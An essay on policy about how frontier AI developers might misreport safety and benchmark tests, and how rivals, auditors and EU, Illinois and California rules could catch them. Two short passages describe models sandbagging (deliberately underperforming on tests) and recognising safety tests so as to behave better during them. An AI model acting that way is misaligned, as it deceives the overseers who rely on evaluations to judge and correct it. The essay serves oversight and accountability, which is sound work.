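The programming benchmarks that OpenAI and Cursor criticised were voluntary. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any time, has almost nothing like a car's emissions test. Governments have begun to make developers describe how they test their models and control the risks, and Illinois will soon make them pay for audits. A developer that wanted to cheat would mostly have to misreport tests it designed and ran itself.

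### What developers have to declare

Since August 2025, Articles 53 to 55 of the European Union's AI Act have required suppliers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also carry out their own evaluations of them and reduce the risks they find. Fines for most breaches of the Act can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

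An Illinois law signed in July 2026 covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

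According to Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois auditor may see unredacted documents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses the auditor and writes the framework, including the thresholds at which it will treat a model as dangerous. An honest audit could therefore pass a company that had set itself weak rules.

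California regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 require auditors to register, bar auditors with conflicts of interest, and let organisations apply for a higher, state-approved status. The ban on unregistered auditors begins in 2029. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that a company sued over harm from its model may cite an audit in its defence, though the audit will not be conclusive. Newsom also asked for advice on stationing auditors inside AI companies.

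The US government relies on voluntary promises. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government early access to new models, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

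The day after the signing, Trump said the companies would watch one another, according to Head Topics' *Six AI Giants Self-Regulate in White House Agreement Under Trump*. None of the four promises gives a company a role in checking another.

### What a rival could find out

A rival can examine a publicly available model and read whatever its developer publishes. Illinois will require developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, partly to help people verify claims about models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table sorts the main deceptions by how much a rival could learn without the developer's help.

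| Possible deception | What a rival can do | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a different model from the one tested | Repeat the published tests on the released model | Whether the developer switched models before release or changed the model afterwards |
| Training on a benchmark's answers | Look for memorised answers, or write new questions of the same kind | Whether the developer did it deliberately |
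| Publishing a false score | Run the benchmark with the published settings | Whether the developer invented the score or used settings it did not disclose |
| Leaving out a bad result | Run the missing test | Whether the developer had already run it |
| Falsifying internal test records | Compare the released model's behaviour with the developer's claims | What the original records contained |
| Hiding the dangers of an unreleased model | Almost nothing | Whether the model exists |

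Checking a score requires some statistics, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a developer claims its model got 400 of a benchmark's 500 questions right, and a rival runs the same benchmark and counts 370. Random variation between two runs would produce a gap that large only about 2 per cent of the time, and less often if the model usually gives consistent answers. That justifies further checking. But a rival that checked 50 honest scores could expect to find about one such gap by chance, so reporting only the worst result would be misleading.

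Even a real gap between a developer's published score and a rival's result may have an innocent explanation. Scores in Cursor's experiment depended heavily on what the models could look up, so two honest testers using different software can get very different results. A rival's failure to reproduce a score is strong evidence of cheating only if the developer disclosed the instructions, tools, number of attempts and computing time behind it, as computer makers must disclose their settings to SPEC.

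New questions can expose contamination that a search for memorised answers has missed. If five models each score about 3 points lower on the new questions than on the old ones, and a sixth scores 20 points lower, the new questions are probably not much harder, and the sixth model has probably learned something specific to the old ones. Writing questions of equal difficulty takes skilled people, and rival developers already employ them to test their own models.

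To catch a switched model, a rival needs something to compare it with. It can ask the model a thousand questions on the day of release and again a month later, and differences in the answers may show that the model has changed. But it cannot question the version that the developer tested before release. Meta's Llama 4 was an easier case because people could try both the chatbot entered on the public leaderboard and the ordinary version.

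Unlike refrigerators, most leading models run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can see which customer is asking and could send a rival's questions to a better-behaved model. A rival could reduce this risk by having someone else open the account. The model could also recognise a safety test by its style and behave better during it, so the rival might need to disguise the test as ordinary work.

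Rivals may be unable to detect the most serious deceptions. Illinois defines catastrophic risk to include harm from developing, storing or using a model, because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. A rival cannot test a model that another company has not released, and it will learn of a bad result there only if an employee talks. Official auditors and inspectors have a clear advantage over rivals here, as they did over SmithKline in the Dyazide case.

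### Access on the other company's terms

A company can buy a competitor's refrigerator and take it apart, but a company that uses a competitor's AI model over the internet has only a contract, which the developer writes and can end. Developers have good reason to stop competitors from training on their models' answers, but a ban broad enough to prevent that might also cover testing, and a rival might then have to break the contract or abandon the test. Even if the contract allows testing, a test that asks a thousand questions about making poisons will look like misuse, and the developer may close the account before it knows who is asking.

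Ordinary access also limits safety testing. If a tester asks how to make a weapon and gets no explanation, they cannot easily tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed some filters for each other in 2025, but Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that required reading the models' private reasoning.

Outside assessors invited by a developer can learn more than rivals can. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving some of them early versions of GPT-5, models with fewer safeguards, and the text of a model's reasoning. The reasoning text can reveal "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says no payment depends on the results.

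In return, assessors give up some control over what they publish. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's article require research to be "submitted to OpenAI for review and approval in writing prior to any publication". Results from an unreleased OpenAI model count as confidential even if the assessor produced them. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published reports. But a developer with something to hide could use the same clause to suppress a report. These terms apply to invited assessors, and a competitor has even less reason to let the company it is accusing decide whether it can publish.

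### Evidence that changes overnight

Trinity's guardrails stayed beside the road, so Joshua Harman and later the government's engineers could measure them. An AI developer that learns of a complaint can change its model for every customer the same day. If it does, a regulator that begins testing a week later will test the changed model and may conclude that the accuser was wrong.

A quick correction is good for the public, and an honest developer would make one too, but it does harm the investigation into what the developer knew and when. Recordings of the earlier answers help, but the accused can say the rival altered them or chose the worst ones, much as BYD objected that Great Wall had kept the cars it tested. Models that anyone can download avoid this problem, because a rival, a regulator and a university can each keep the original file and repeat the test on it.

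### Reasons not to accuse

Plambeck and Taylor expect competitors to test one another when a few large companies with well-known brands dominate a market, as they do in frontier AI. But they assume in their model that a regulator will take a faulty product off the market, and an AI developer that proves its rival published a false score would get no similar reward. Illinois can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers, and the accuser gets none of it. The accuser's main gain would be the damage to its rival's reputation.

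A developer that accused a rival of contamination would also risk embarrassment, because the rival might then inspect the accuser's models, and the accuser probably has no idea what a determined search would find. The cigarette companies had the same reason to keep quiet about ventilated filters. OpenAI published the memorised answers it found in its own model, but it was criticising the benchmark rather than a rival.

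Few companies have the equipment and skill to test a leading model thoroughly, so the accused developer can easily guess who complained and retaliate. It can publish its own tests of the accuser's models or, if the accuser is a customer, cut off the accuser's access to its models. A company that depends on another developer's model could lose part of its product by reporting a fault. Autoliv took a similar risk with the carmakers it supplied.

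Competition law matters less when a company tests a rival's public model on its own than when competitors meet. In meetings, they might exchange release dates or quietly agree on a level of safety that none will exceed, as the German carmakers did with diesel exhaust. The White House accord commits its signatories to regular meetings on standards and best practices. These could produce the comparable tests that rivals need, but they could also lead to an understanding that companies won't examine each other too closely. Publishing the agreed tests and keeping business plans out of the meetings would lower that risk.

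### Where a rival could complain

The AI Act offers three ways to report a breach, none designed for rival developers. The first, under Article 89, covers the duties of companies that supply general-purpose models and is open only to "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on those models. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) tells complainants to show that they qualify, explain their reasons and include enough information for officials to assess the claim.

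A developer that sells a product running on a competitor's model should qualify as a downstream provider, much as Nissan was placed with Mitsubishi. Other rivals might also qualify, because the Act's definition covers companies "regardless of whether the AI model is provided by themselves", according to SpringLex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*. Read literally, this would make Google a downstream provider because it builds a chatbot on its own model, and might let it complain about OpenAI's. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes the channel as one for systems that contain a model "from another provider". A rival without a supply contract could therefore argue that it qualifies, but officials might not agree.

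Article 85 of the EU AI Act allows anyone, including a competitor, to file a complaint. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* interprets it as requiring no special interest in the case. A company can use the Commission's complaints tool to report an AI system that the Commission's AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built on its maker's own model. The tool excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so Anthropic could use it to report a fault in ChatGPT as a product but not to allege that OpenAI had failed to evaluate the underlying model properly.

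Neither form is anonymous. The Commission promises confidentiality, but PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after closing a file and that the accused company can obtain access to the file to defend itself. A third channel accepts anonymous reports from individuals with a professional connection to the companies concerned, so it suits an employee who has seen falsified records far better than a competitor that has only tested the product.

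A complaint does not guarantee a verdict either. Authorities must take an Article 85 complaint "into account" in their market surveillance, according to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, but this does not oblige them to repeat the test and publish the result. Great Wall seems never to have received a public answer to its complaint about BYD. If a complaint is only that a developer advertised an inflated benchmark score, it may fall outside the AI Act, and the Commission's general form is not for breaches of other laws.

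Only the attorney general can enforce the new Illinois law, so a rival can send him evidence but cannot sue under it. The law's anonymous reporting process is for a developer's own employees, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so is the right to use the attorney general's hotline. Wilson Sonsini's account indicates that New York also bars private suits and that only the attorney general can seek civil penalties in California.

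An American developer could still sue a rival for false advertising under the Lanham Act, as Mylan and the plywood mills did. Its case would be strongest if the rival had made an exact claim. If the rival advertised a score of 95 per cent on a named test, and a careful laboratory using the published settings got 70, the developer could argue that the claim was false and not merely unproven, which Mylan never managed. The developer might find it harder to prove that it lost business because of the score, since buyers also consider price, speed and their own trials.

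A promise that a model is "safe" or "responsibly tested" would be much harder to challenge. The Barclay case shows that a literally true number can still deceive, but smokers took Barclay's number for an official one. An AI developer could answer that nobody would mistake its results for official ones, because everybody knows companies run their own tests. A lawsuit might force the developer to hand over internal records, but the accuser would probably have to hand over its own as well.

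### Challenge tests by a neutral laboratory

None of the rules above gives rivals a regular way to settle such disputes. Methods from other industries could be adapted, starting with the challenge tests that trade associations have run for appliances.

In an AI scheme, each developer would register its important claims, with the exact test, the settings and an allowance for random variation. To dispute a claim, a rival would name it and deposit the cost of testing it. The laboratory would run the test several times through an account the developer could not recognise, then publish the result. The challenge would stay private until then, so that a company could not use an unproven accusation to spoil a competitor's launch.

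Challenges from rivals would work well for a numerical score, but less well for a claim such as "we found no serious risk". The developer would have to state what it had tested and what result it would have counted as serious. The scheme could deny its seal to vague claims. Companies might respond by making fewer precise claims, which would leave rivals less to challenge.

A public test can also leak into training data. The laboratory could write secret questions to prevent this, but a developer that failed them could object that it had never claimed a score on them. The best compromise is probably to run both sets. The public questions would check the published score, and the secret ones would show whether the ability is real, since a model built for the test would pass only the public set.

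Who chooses the laboratory also matters. If developers pay it and can switch to another, it may become as reluctant to offend them as PharmaKinetics was to offend Bolar. California's rules on auditors' independence would help, and they would almost certainly keep a rival from doing the audit itself. But they apply to audits of compliance with state law, and might not cover a laboratory checking benchmark scores. If every developer paid into a fund and an outside body assigned a laboratory to each case, the accused company could not replace it.

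### Keeping the model that was tested

American drug laboratories must keep samples of what they test, and developers could similarly keep a copy of each tested model. The copy would have to include the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), the standing instructions given to it, its filters, the software that lets it use other programs, and a record of the settings. With the weights alone, an examiner could get quite different answers from those the model gave in the test.

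The developer could keep the copy itself at first. On the day of the test, it could give a regulator the copy's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the files. In a dispute, an inspector could recalculate the fingerprint to tell whether the stored files were the originals. This would protect the files better than PharmaKinetics protected Bolar's capsules.

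A fingerprint cannot prove that the registered model was the one tested. An independent tester would have to run the model or watch the developer run it. A fingerprint also cannot show that customers receive the registered model, so inspectors would need to compare the stored copy's answers with those of the public service, or examine the computers that run the service.

The best objection to retaining copies of a model is that they could be stolen. A rival or criminal who stole the weights could run the model and remove its safeguards, and every extra copy creates another place to steal from. Storing the copies in the developer's own vault would avoid adding a location outside the company, but the developer could then claim to have lost them. The penalty for losing a registered copy would therefore have to be at least as serious as the consequences of failing the test.

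Storing old models should be affordable. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would occupy two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Keeping old models usable would cost more, since they may need old software and particular chips, and developers change their products often. A sensible rule might cover only the versions used for an official declaration and any later version with substantially different safeguards. The new American rules already require developers or auditors to keep audit reports, but a report only records what somebody concluded about a model, and retesting requires the model itself. Illinois developers must keep each report for the life of the model plus five years, and California auditors must keep theirs for ten.

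### Protected access for rivals' testers

A developer could also promise not to close a rival's account or sue it for honest testing. The promise would need to state how much testing it covered. The rival would need to keep its testers apart from the people who train its models, delete the test answers afterwards, and tell the developer about any dangerous weakness before publishing. The developer could have, say, 30 days to correct factual errors and remove details that would help criminals, but could not veto the conclusion.

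OpenAI's work with outside assessors shows that a developer can arrange some outside testing, including of less restricted models. The main difficulty with giving a competitor this access is that it can use what it sees in its own work. A leading model's answers and private reasoning are useful training material, and testers will remember what they studied when they return to other work. Logging every question would make large-scale copying easier to detect, but it would not help detect a tester reusing a good idea. Developers could reasonably limit rivals to testing released models and give internal access only to neutral assessors.

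Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models voluntarily, but a developer that knew of a serious fault in its model could decline to take part or withdraw before the next round. Governments could require developers to give rivals access, but a company might then have to admit competitors that were more interested in its secrets than its safety record. A narrower law could require developers to allow only checks of claims they had published about models already on sale. It would not let rivals examine unreleased models, and would mainly stop developers from shutting down testing that rivals can already do.
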